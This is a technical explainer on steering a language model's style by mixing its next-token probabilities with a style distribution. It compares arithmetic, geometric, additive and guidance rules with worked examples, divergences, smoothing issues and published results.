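# Mixing a language model's next-token probabilities with a style distribution: methods, mixing weights and effects on fidelity and coherence

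## What is being mixed when a language model is steered toward a style?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To generate text, software picks one of those pieces, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. These repeated choices determine vocabulary, formality, sentence length and phrasing, so changing the style requires changing the probabilities. Developers usually do this by training the model further on texts in the desired style or by describing the style in the prompt. Mixing instead leaves the model unchanged and blends its probabilities, at every step, with a second set that represents the style.

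The mixture combines two probability distributions over the next token: p, from the base model being steered, and q, the style distribution. Usually q comes from a table of short word sequences counted in a corpus, from a separate language model trained on texts in the style, or from the base model itself under a different prompt. The mixing weight λ sets how strongly q counts, and at λ = 0 the base model's output is unchanged. The style distribution may also be called a "style template distribution", but that term is not standard and has no fixed meaning. Ahmed (2026) uses "style prior" in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, and Hsu and Glass (2006) use "style model" in *Style & Topic Language Model Adaptation Using HMM-LDA*.

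### From scores to a next token

Language models work in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the network computes one raw score per token. This score is the logit, and it can be any real number. A function called the softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

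probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

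Many steering methods use the exponential in this formula. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's share by about 2.7 before the rescaling. Adding 1 to the logit for "your" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.32, and the other three probabilities shrink in proportion. Adding 1 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

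A token must still be chosen using these probabilities. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same prefix always yields the same text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that such text is generic and often quite repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" comes up about three times in twenty. Sampling can also draw unsuitable tokens, because the small probabilities of many such tokens can add up. If 10,000 unsuitable tokens have a probability of 0.00001 each, the chance of drawing one of them is 10 percent at each step, and a sentence of twenty tokens has only about a 12 percent chance of avoiding them all.

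Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every logit by a number τ before applying the softmax. At τ = 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. At τ = 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, so sampling is close to greedy choice. At τ = 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. "All" stays ahead of "the" at every setting because temperature doesn't change the order of the words, although a style distribution can.

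### One step with two distributions

For the same prefix, suppose q comes from the letters of an old-fashioned writer whose thanks are nearly always for something of the recipient's. This invented q gives "your" a probability of 0.60. The simplest way to combine p and q is a weighted average, (1−λ)p + λq. Other methods multiply probabilities or add logits, and they behave differently.

| Next token | Base model, p | Style distribution, q | Mixture, λ = 0.2 | Mixture, λ = 0.5 |
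|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.372 | 0.270 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.265 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.090 |

At λ = 0.2, "all" is still the most probable word, so greedy decoding would still choose it, but sampling would produce "your" 24 percent of the time. "Your" becomes the most probable word near λ = 0.37.

If the draw yields "your", the software appends it, and both models compute new distributions from "So long and thanks for your". The base model has to continue from a word it had ranked third. The loop repeats until a draw produces the token that marks the end of the text.

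Because p depends on the whole prefix, a word that q made more likely continues to influence p once it is chosen. A few archaic words early in a text make further archaic words more likely, even under the base model alone. A word that fits badly also affects later predictions, and the basic loop never removes it.

Mixing works only if both distributions cover the same tokens. *DLLG* (2026) combines the logits of several specialised models, all from the Qwen2.5 family so that they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Every model receives the same prefix, and a small extra network predicts new mixing weights at each step, whereas simple style mixing uses one fixed λ throughout. Neither method changes the parameters of the combined models.

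### Style, content and coherence

Steered text can be judged on style fidelity, content fidelity and coherence, and it can do well on one while failing another. Style fidelity is how closely the output matches the target style. Content fidelity is how well it keeps the facts and meaning that the base model, or a source text, would have conveyed. Coherence means that the text is grammatical, doesn't get stuck in loops, and has sentences that follow from one another. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha et al., 2025) describes nearly the same division as the traditional one for text style transfer, the task of rewriting a given text in another style. Its third criterion is fluency, which is narrower than coherence because sentences can be fluent without following from one another.

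A reply can match a style without being coherent or faithful to the original content. In *Steering Output Style and Topic in Neural Response Generation*, Wang, Jojic and colleagues (2017) adapted a model trained on Twitter conversations to the speech of particular characters. When asked "Where are you?", the unadapted model replied "i'm on my way to london now." The version styled after President Kennedy replied "i am on the question of the united states", which sounds like a speech but doesn't answer the question and barely makes sense. The Star Wars version replied "we're heading to the dark side of jabba's palace", which is in style, grammatical and answers the question, but no longer mentions London. That loss is harmless for a game character but would be a serious error for a travel assistant.

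Measurements also show that a method can match an author's style closely while losing much of the meaning. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) compares ways of imitating individual authors and scores style and meaning separately. On Reddit posts, the "Simple" baseline, run on a Llama model, scored 0.849 on one measure of closeness to the target author but only 0.205 on one measure of preserved meaning. Its outputs also scored 0.571 for word pairs shared with the author's sample texts, which looks more like copying than restyling. STYLL, run on a Qwen model, scored lower on style (0.651) but much higher on meaning (0.710), so a ranking by style alone would put Simple ahead of it.

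Content fidelity is hard to judge because a change of style replaces words, and a crude comparison of wording will count those replacements as lost content. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that judgements of content must account for the intended style shift, so that a radical restyling may count against the output somewhat, but less than a content change unrelated to style. It also argues that fluency can be judged without comparing the output with the source.

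### Perplexity and divergence

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values for more predictable text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

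Perplexity depends on which model scores the text, so Ahmed reports two versions. Style perplexity scores the output with the style distribution, as a proxy for style fidelity, and base-model perplexity scores it with the base model, as a proxy for fluency. Greedy text, which is highly predictable by construction, can still be dull and repetitive. Mukherjee and colleagues found that perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model that researchers often use for this purpose, correlated only weakly with human ratings of fluency.

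KL divergence compares two distributions instead of scoring a text. For each token it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it averages these logarithms using the first distribution as weights:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For the p and q in the table above, this gives 0.85 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.87 bits. The two values generally differ, sometimes greatly, and KL(p‖q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under p.

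Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties. It averages the two distributions, computes the KL divergence from each to that average, and takes the mean of the two results. The value is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds 1 bit. For p and q in the table, it is 0.20 bits.

Even a small Jensen–Shannon divergence can change which word is most probable. In the table, the mixture at λ = 0.5 diverges from p by about 0.05 bits, and its most probable word is already different. In Ahmed's experiments with word-sequence counts, the average divergence between the base model's original and steered distributions reached only about 0.06 bits at λ = 1. A shift of that size, repeated at step after step, can produce an entirely different text.

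Researchers can also measure style by computing the divergence between a source text and its rewritten version. For English sentiment transfer, which turns positive statements into negative ones or the reverse, Mukherjee and colleagues found that Jensen–Shannon divergence had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of style, compared with 0.51 for a trained classifier's accuracy. For removing toxicity from English text, the correlations were lower, at 0.41 and 0.36 respectively.

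### From speech recognition to large models

Researchers blended language models long before large neural ones existed. Heafield, Geigle and colleagues, in *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient*, trace the weighted average of models to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980 and the weighted product to Klakow in 1998. Speech recognition gave researchers an early reason to model style separately. Hsu and Glass wanted to transcribe university lectures, and found that other lectures matched the spoken style but rarely the subject, while textbooks matched the subject but not how people talk, so they interpolated a style model with topic models. In machine translation, Koehn and Schroeder (2007), in *Experiments in Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation*, combined a language model built from a large collection of European Parliament speeches with one built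 from about a million words of news commentary, and chose the weight that gave the lowest perplexity on separate news text. Wang and colleagues cited that work as a precedent when they applied the idea to neural dialogue, multiplying the base model's distribution by a speaker's at each step. Current work blends large models for purposes well beyond style. For example, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) adjusts a large model's logits by the difference between those of two other models, and shows that this amounts to a product of distributions.

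Mixing was less likely to damage content in the older settings of speech recognition and machine translation. The recording or source sentence constrained the output, so mixing mostly affected the choice between candidates that already had roughly the right content. When a model writes freely from a short prompt, it has no comparable constraint, so the mixed probabilities must determine both the content and the style.

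People accept that risk for practical reasons, the first being that the base model stays frozen. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that many organisations can reach a model only through a hosted service and cannot alter its weights. Several major services do, however, let users add a bias to chosen logits. The paper's method, tested on mathematics and reasoning, adds the same list of biases at every step, which resembles mixing in a style distribution that ignores the prefix. A q that responds to the prefix needs more access, since its adjustments change with every token.

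Mixing also requires little style text. Wang and colleagues aimed to capture a speaker's style from only thousands of sentences, compared with tens of millions of Twitter conversations for the base model, and one of Ahmed's style distributions came from a single novel, *Don Quixote*. A user can change the strength of the style, λ, while the program runs, for example from 0.1 for one paragraph to 0 for the next, without new training. Mixing does add computation at every step. The addition is slight with a table of counts, but a second neural network means running two models for each token. *DLLG* notes that the added delay can still be small if there is enough hardware to run them in parallel.

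## How do arithmetic and geometric mixing differ?

Arithmetic mixing takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. Geometric mixing takes a weighted product and rescales it to sum to one. For a candidate token x, the formulas are:

arithmetic: m(x) = (1−λ) p(x) + λ q(x)

geometric: g(x) = p(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ / Z, where Z = Σₓ p(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ

Arithmetic and geometric mixing both return p at λ = 0 and q at λ = 1. Researchers working with n-gram tables call them linear and log-linear interpolation. Statisticians who combine forecasts call them linear and logarithmic pooling, and machine-learning researchers often call them a mixture of experts and a product of experts.

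Geometric mixing is the same operation as averaging logits. Write a(x) for the base model's logits and b(x) for the style model's. The softmax gives log p(x) = a(x) − A, where A is one number shared by every token, and likewise log q(x) = b(x) − B. The logarithm of the weighted product is therefore

log g(x) = (1−λ) a(x) + λ b(x) − C

where C is again the same for every token and so drops out in the softmax. Software can therefore average the two sets of logits, apply the softmax once and obtain g.

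### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is '"Stay," he' and only four tokens can follow. The base model has learned modern prose, and the style distribution comes from old romances in which "quoth" is common. At λ = 0.5 the two rules give:

| Next token | p | q | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| replied | 0.25 | 0.099 | 0.175 | 0.257 |
| quoth | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.327 |
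| asked | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.016 |

The arithmetic column is a plain average. For the geometric column, the product for "said" is √(0.60 × 0.10) = 0.245, and the other three products are 0.157, 0.200 and 0.010. The four products add up to Z = 0.612, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities shown.

Greedy decoding would choose "quoth" under arithmetic mixing and "said" under geometric mixing. "Quoth" becomes the most likely word at about λ = 0.44 under arithmetic mixing and λ = 0.54 under geometric mixing, so the same λ doesn't produce the same amount of style under both rules. The rules differ most on "asked", which is three times as likely under arithmetic mixing as under geometric mixing.

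### Why one acts as "or" and the other as "and"

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that sampling from an arithmetic mixture is equivalent to a two-stage draw. The software picks the base model with probability 1−λ or the style model with probability λ, then samples a token from that model alone. Token x therefore has a total probability of (1−λ) p(x) + λ q(x), which is m(x). This means a token can come up if either p or q makes it likely. For example, the style model contributes 0.400 of the 0.425 probability of "quoth". The probability of "asked" cannot fall below 0.05, half its base probability, however unlikely the style model makes it.

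This equivalence also saves computation, because only one model has to run at each step. Fu and colleagues measured speeds 1.78 to 2.68 times those of conventional ensembles. When the software returns to a model it has not used for several tokens, that model processes the tokens it missed in a single pass. The shortcut works for sampling but not for greedy decoding, which needs the full average to find the most probable token.

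Geometric mixing corresponds to agreement between draws. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) interprets a product of probabilities as the chance that independent draws from each distribution land on the same outcome. In the example, a token drawn from p and a token drawn from q match about 12.5 percent of the time. Among these matches, "said" accounts for 48 percent, "quoth" for 32, "replied" for 20 and "asked" for 0.1. Geometric mixing at λ = 0.5 takes the square roots of these shares and rescales them, which makes the shares more even but leaves a share of zero at zero.

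Under geometric mixing, a token therefore needs support from both p and q, and a near-zero probability in either nearly rules it out. If q("asked") dropped from 0.001 to one in a million, its geometric probability would drop from 0.016 to about 0.0005, while its arithmetic probability would stay at 0.05. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logical terms, OR for the mixture and AND for the product. *When to Ensemble* (2025) applies this effect by trying the geometric mean as one way to concentrate the distribution when averaging several models leaves no token with a probability above 0.5.

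The choice also affects later tokens. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the product suits next-token prediction better, because a token drawn from a mixture may have support from only one model. The other models must then continue from a prefix to which they gave low probability. The base model gives "quoth" a probability of 0.05, but must continue from it in 42.5 percent of arithmetic draws and 32.7 percent of geometric draws.

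When p and q disagree sharply, geometric mixing can shift probability to tokens that neither model favours. Suppose p gives 0.9 to one token and 0.001 to each of 100 others, while q gives 0.9 to a different token and 0.001 to each of the rest. Both models and their arithmetic mixture give a total of 9.9 percent to the 99 tokens that neither model favours. The geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 gives them 62 percent, because before normalisation each favourite falls from 0.9 to 0.03 while the other tokens stay at 0.001. If most of those 99 tokens are unsuitable, geometric mixing is more likely to produce an error than either model alone.

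### Two directions of the KL divergence

Each rule also gives the distribution r that is closest to p and q together, as measured by KL divergence. The two rules use different directions of the divergence.

Take first the divergences from r to the models. Because the weights 1−λ and λ add up to one, the logarithms combine:

(1−λ) KL(r‖p) + λ KL(r‖q) = Σₓ r(x) log [ r(x) / (p(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ) ]

The denominator is the weighted product, which equals Z g(x). The right-hand side is therefore KL(r‖g) − log Z. The second term doesn't depend on r, and the first is zero only when r = g, so the geometric mixture is the unique minimiser.

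In the other direction, r appears only inside the logarithm:

(1−λ) KL(p‖r) + λ KL(q‖r) = c − Σₓ m(x) log r(x)

Here c is the sum of the terms that don't contain r, and m is the arithmetic mixture. The right-hand side equals KL(m‖r) plus a constant, so it is smallest when r = m.

The directions produce "and" and "or" because a KL divergence averages over its first distribution. KL(r‖q) becomes large when r gives probability to tokens that q makes very unlikely, so the best r avoids such tokens. KL(q‖r) becomes large when r gives too little probability to tokens that are common under q, and the best r then covers everything that either model makes common. Values for the four-token example, in nats, confirm the result:

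| Candidate r | Average of KL(r‖p) and KL(r‖q) | Average of KL(p‖r) and KL(q‖r) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.545 | 0.348 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.491 | 0.402 |

Papers differ on which direction they call "forward". *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which proves both results, uses the name for the first direction, whereas Razafindralambo and colleagues use it for the second. Writing out the order of the two distributions avoids the confusion.

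### One family of means

Averages and products are two members of a larger family. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive the family by replacing the KL divergence with the α-divergence, a measure that has an adjustable parameter α:

D_α(r‖p) = [1 − Σₓ r(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)] / (α(1−α))

Their theorem covers any number of models p₁, …, p_K with positive weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to one, and any real α other than 0 and 1. As long as the normalising constant Z is positive and finite, exactly one distribution r minimises the weighted sum of D_α(r‖p_k), and it is the generalised mean

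r(x) = (1/Z) (Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)^τ)^(1/τ), with τ = 1 − α

The proof sets the derivative of the weighted sum to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. This makes r(x)^(α−1) Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)^(1−α) the same for every x, and solving for r(x) gives the formula. Chan and colleagues state the theorem for probabilities of whole texts, but the same algebra applies to next tokens. The divergence approaches KL(pₖ‖r) as α approaches 0 and τ approaches 1, which gives arithmetic mixing, and KL(r‖pₖ) as α approaches 1 and τ approaches 0, which gives geometric mixing.

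With equal weights, the family gives these probabilities in the example:

| Rule | τ | said | replied | quoth | asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.200 | 0.004 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.230 | 0.005 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.400 | 0.257 | 0.327 | 0.016 |
| Fisher–Rao midpoint | 1/2 | 0.369 | 0.206 | 0.388 | 0.038 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.051 |
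| Maximum | +∞ | 0.343 | 0.143 | 0.457 | 0.057 |

When τ ≤ 0, a token has zero probability in the mixture if any model gives it zero, but when τ > 0, this happens only if every model does. The probability of "quoth" rises with each row of the table as the rule shifts from favoring tokens that are likely under all the models to favoring tokens that are likely under at least one. The maximum is also the union operator in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer et al., 2023).

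Razafindralambo and colleagues credit Shun-ichi Amari with an earlier optimality theorem of this kind, from 2007. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) presents these means as Hölder pooling functions.

The Fisher–Rao row comes from a third way of moving between two distributions. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, take the square root of every probability. Since the squares of these roots add up to one, each distribution becomes a point on a sphere. The shortest path along the surface between the two points is the Fisher–Rao geodesic:

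s(x) = [ sin((1−λ)Θ) √p(x) + sin(λΘ) √q(x) ]² / sin²Θ, where cos Θ = Σₓ √(p(x) q(x))

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a generalised mean with τ = 1/2, apart from a slight difference in how λ sets the weights, so it lies between the other two rules. Herrmann and colleagues use the path to steer a model toward or away from the predictions of a small module attached to it. The module's predictions are often more spread out than the full model's, so moving along the path also changes how random the output is. They offer an optional correction that restores the original entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

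Razafindralambo and colleagues give a reason for keeping τ between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a mixture in that range gives every token a log-probability at least as high as the average of its log-probabilities under the individual models. This holds for the geometric mixture because its log-probability is that average minus log Z, and Z never exceeds one. In the example, every token's log-probability is 0.49 nats above its average.

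The guarantee fails outside the range. The minimum gives "asked", the token on which p and q differ most, a probability of 0.004, below the 0.010 that corresponds to the average of its log-probabilities. The maximum falls below the corresponding value for "replied", where p and q are closest. The guarantee is modest because it compares the mixture with the average model, not with the better of the two.

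### The additive form and its hidden temperature

Many steering programs leave the base logits at full strength and add λ log q to them. The result is the additive form, p(x) q(x)^λ, rescaled to sum to one. It is a geometric mixture in disguise:

p q^λ = ( p^(1/(1+λ)) q^(λ/(1+λ)) )^(1+λ)

Inside the brackets is a geometric mixture with weight λ/(1+λ). Raising it to the power 1+λ multiplies its logits by 1+λ, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/(1+λ). The additive form therefore restyles the distribution and sharpens it in one step. In the example:

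| λ in the additive form | Equivalent geometric weight | Equivalent temperature | said | replied | quoth | asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.600 | 0.249 | 0.141 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.481 | 0.198 | 0.320 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.061 | 0.791 | below 0.001 |

The row for λ = 1 matches the coincidence experiment above, where the software kept a token only if both draws produced it. In true geometric mixing, λ = 1 would give q alone. Readers therefore need to know each system's formula before comparing values of λ.

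The sharpening happens even when q equals p and there is no style to add. Geometric mixing then returns p at every λ, but the additive form returns p^(1+λ), which is p at a lower temperature. An experiment that compares additive steering with the unsteered model at the same temperature setting therefore changes both the style and the effective temperature, so part of any rise in predictability or repetition may come from the temperature. Sampling the additive logits at temperature 1+λ removes the sharpening and gives a geometric mixture. The lower temperature does not affect greedy decoding.

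The additive form has an advantage when q carries little information, as often happens at individual steps with a small style corpus. If q gives every token the same probability, adding λ log q leaves the base model's distribution p unchanged. Geometric mixing with the same q flattens the distribution, and at λ = 0.5 the probability of "said" falls from 0.60 to 0.43.

Dekoninck and colleagues avoid the hidden temperature by dividing by the total weight. They show that the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to several models is the softmax of (Σ wᵢ log qᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ). The theorem requires a positive total weight and a nonzero probability for every token in every model. In their formulas, adding a styled model to the base model with equal weights gives a geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 and temperature 1.

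### Weights above 1 and below 0

At λ > 1 the exponent of p turns negative. Rewriting the geometric formula shows the effect:

p^(1−λ) q^λ = q · (q/p)^(λ−1)

The mixture starts from q and boosts every token by how much more likely it is under q than under p. This method, called guidance, exaggerates the difference between the models. At λ = 1.5, "quoth" rises to 0.97, above its 0.80 in q. "Replied" (0.019) also overtakes "said" (0.012). The two words are almost equally likely under the style distribution, but "said" is much more common in ordinary prose, so it is less characteristic of the style.

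Dekoninck and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13b about pandas, combining a version prompted to be formal with the unprompted version, using weights of 2 and −1 respectively. This is geometric mixing at λ = 2. With the formal prompt alone, the answer began "Certainly! Pandas are fascinating creatures". With mixing, it began "Certainly, user." and gave the animal's scientific name, but contained the error "a intriguing".

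The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. If a fifth token is added to the four, with probability 0.0001 under q and one in a billion under p, its score at λ = 2 is q²/p = 10, compared with 12.8 for "quoth". The guided mixture would then choose the fifth token about 44 percent of the time. Programs that use guidance therefore need to exclude tokens below some minimum probability before applying the ratio.

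A negative λ steers away from the style. At λ = −0.5, "quoth" falls from 0.05 to 0.004 and "said" falls from 0.60 to 0.51, while "asked" rises from 0.10 to 0.35 only because it is rare in the old romances. A negative λ thus promotes words that are rare in the style, whether or not they suit the sentence. Heafield and colleagues mention a use for this with n-gram models: if one model covers several domains and another covers only unwanted ones, a negative weight on the second divides its probabilities out of the first.

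Arithmetic mixing does not extend in this way because it can produce negative probabilities. At λ = 1.5 it gives "said" a probability of −0.15, and at λ = −0.5 it gives "quoth" −0.325. The Fisher–Rao path always yields valid probabilities because its last step is squaring. But squaring also makes the probability of "quoth" grow again after it reaches zero near λ = −0.25, so a stronger push away from the style would bring its most typical word back.

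Weights that sum to zero are a limiting case. Balsubramani shows that weights of 1 and −1, which divide one model's probabilities by another's, reproduce the contrastive decoding score, a measure of how much more probable a token is under a strong model than under a weak one. Dekoninck and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because nothing keeps the result close to either model.

### Tokens the style corpus never contained

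A style corpus is small and a vocabulary is large, so most tokens never follow a given prefix in the corpus. Plain counting would give them q = 0. Smoothing replaces those zeros with small positive values, and geometric mixing is very sensitive to the values chosen. The table below varies q for "asked" and keeps the other scores fixed:

| q("asked") | Arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.1 |
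|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.073 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 0.038 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.050 | 0.0000005 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing q by 1,000 divides the token's score by 1,000^λ, a factor of about 32 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 0.1. A q of zero removes the token at any positive λ, even 0.001, so the mixture could never produce a word that the corpus lacks. If the corpus is a single novel, those words would include most names and technical terms that a user might ask about. The additive form is equally sensitive because it uses the same factor q^λ.

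The effect of geometric mixing depends on the ratio between the style probabilities of seen and unseen tokens. Suppose a prefix occurs 20 times in the corpus, one token follows it 10 times, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If smoothing adds 1 to every count, the frequent token is 11 times as probable as an unseen one. If it adds 0.001, the ratio is 10,001 to 1, even though the unseen token's probability only falls from 0.000020 to 0.000014. At λ = 0.5, the style distribution raises the seen token relative to the unseen one by a factor of 3.3 with the first constant and 100 with the second. The choice of constant therefore changes the strength of the style about thirtyfold, and a reported λ is hard to interpret without it.

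The n-gram models of Heafield and colleagues use backoff. If a five-word sequence never occurred, the model looks up the last four words, then the last three, and multiplies by a penalty each time. An unseen continuation then gets a probability based on how often the word follows shorter contexts.

Another option is to blend a little of the base model into q. If an unseen token receives probability ε p(x) in q, its geometric score is p(x)^(1−λ) (ε p(x))^λ = ε^λ p(x). All unseen tokens are then scaled down by the same factor, ε^λ, and keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Because this factor depends only on ε and λ, the developer can set the penalty directly rather than let a smoothing constant determine it.

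Words missing from one model's vocabulary cause a related problem. Heafield and colleagues give an example in which two models each know one word the other lacks. If each model assigns its "unknown word" probability to the missing word, the probabilities in the linear mixture add up to 1.3 rather than 1. The SRILM toolkit avoids this by assigning zero instead. This works in an average, but in a product it would give zero probability to every word that either vocabulary lacks.

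Neural style models rarely cause these problems by themselves, since the softmax gives every token a positive probability. But keeping only the top few tokens of q sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, so in geometric mixing any such cut should come after the mixing.

### Which rule predicts text better?

Heafield and colleagues compared the rules on n-gram models from 21 corpora, including newswire, web text and parliamentary speeches. They tuned one set of weights on transcripts of TED talks and another on news, and measured perplexity on both kinds of text. The best-known result is a perplexity of 72.58 for log-linear interpolation on TED talks, against 75.91 for linear interpolation. The full comparison is less one-sided:

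| Weights tuned on | Tested on | Log-linear | Linear, single table | Linear, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | TED | 72.58 | 75.91 | 76.93 |
| TED | News | 112.31 | 100.43 | 152.37 |
| News | TED | 89.62 | 83.34 | 83.94 |
| News | News | 124.63 | 107.69 | 110.95 |

The "single table" column is an approximation because one backoff table cannot in general reproduce a linear mixture exactly, though the paper proves that it can reproduce a log-linear one. If the approximate version is counted, linear interpolation did better with both sets of weights when the test text was news, the domain of many of the corpora. The paper suggests that log-linear interpolation may do best when every corpus is out of domain, because it favours agreement among all the models. The log-linear weights did not have to sum to one, so those results also include some change of temperature. In a translation system,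 the choice of method made no significant difference to quality. These figures come from n-gram models and measure how well they predict existing text, not the quality of new text in a chosen style.

Balsubramani ran a small test on GPT-2 that worded each question three ways and mixed the three resulting next-token distributions with equal weights. The score was the negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. Geometric mixing did better on colours of objects (5.69 nats against 5.87) and chemical symbols (6.37 against 6.61). Arithmetic mixing did better on capital cities (4.94 against 5.40) and sums (4.77 against 4.99). A fifth task, with only 20 cases, was inconclusive. In the two tasks where arithmetic mixing did better, one wording was much better than the others. Arithmetic mixing benefited from that wording, while geometric mixing gave the weaker ones equal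 influence.

Style mixing often resembles those two tasks, because a q learned from a small corpus usually predicts facts far worse than p does. At λ = 0.5, an arithmetic mixture keeps at least half of the base model's probability for the correct token. A geometric mixture has no such minimum, so it can give a factual word that is rare in the style corpus a probability near zero.

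## Which models can supply the style distribution?

A style distribution learned from a small corpus also reflects the corpus's subjects and gaps in knowledge, and mixing passes these on to the output. How much they affect the output depends on which model supplies q. Besides n-gram tables, researchers have used a small language model trained on the style corpus, the base model with a style prompt, and a pair of models whose difference represents the style.

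### A small language model trained on the style corpus

The most direct approach is to train a second language model on texts in the wanted style and multiply its probabilities with those of the base model. For a chatbot, the formula is:

p(x | question, reply so far)^λ₁ · q(x | reply so far)^λ₂, rescaled to sum to one

In 2017, Wang and colleagues tested this with a base model trained on 46 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, and a style model trained on 6,474 sentences from President Kennedy's speeches. The style model did not receive the question, so only the base model could keep the reply relevant. A developer can choose the two exponents by perplexity on held-out text or by hand. The paper does not report the values used in the test.

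The test had 64 questions on politics, science and technology. Each system generated three replies to every question, and three crowd workers rated each reply from 1 to 5. The workers also ticked replies that were likely to have come from Kennedy or were related to him.

| System | Quality | Judged Kennedy-like |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.681 | 10.4% |
| Multiplied with the Kennedy model | 2.627 | 13.5% |
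| Fine-tuned on the speeches | 2.597 | 20.8% |
| Sentences copied from the speeches | 2.477 | 21.9% |

Mixing did not detectably reduce quality, since the difference of 0.054 is about the size of the standard error on each score. The gain in style was also small. Workers recognised even Kennedy's own sentences only 21.9 percent of the time, so that is a realistic ceiling. Mixing closed about a quarter of the gap between the unsteered system and that ceiling, while fine-tuning closed about nine tenths. A larger exponent on the Kennedy model might have closed more, but the paper reports only one setting.

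A reply about Congress or taxes could also count as "related to" Kennedy on the style question, whatever its phrasing, and many of the questions were political. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from style rather than subject matter.

### The base model under a style prompt

A capable base model can supply q without any style corpus. It runs twice for every token, once with a plain prompt to obtain p and once with an added instruction, such as "answer formally", to obtain q. Because both distributions come from the same model, they reflect the same knowledge and use the same tokenizer. With geometric mixing, λ = 1 is equivalent to ordinary prompting with the instruction, smaller values weaken the instruction's effect and larger values strengthen it.

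The strengthened version is called classifier-free guidance, a name that comes from image generation. Earlier image systems used a separate classifier to push the picture toward a description, and classifier-free guidance replaced it with the image model's own probabilities. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method to text. They start from a distribution that favours texts w from which a reader could guess the prompt c:

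P(w) · P(c|w)^λ

By Bayes' rule, P(c|w) is proportional to P(w|c) / P(w). Substituting this removes the classifier and leaves P(w|c)^λ / P(w)^(λ−1). Applied one token at a time, this is geometric mixing at λ > 1. In one example, GPT4All, a small chatbot, was told to "respond enthusiastically" to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. With ordinary prompting, it gave a flat summary that mentioned Facebook and the 2016 US presidential election. At λ = 5, it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!", but its opening sentences left out both.

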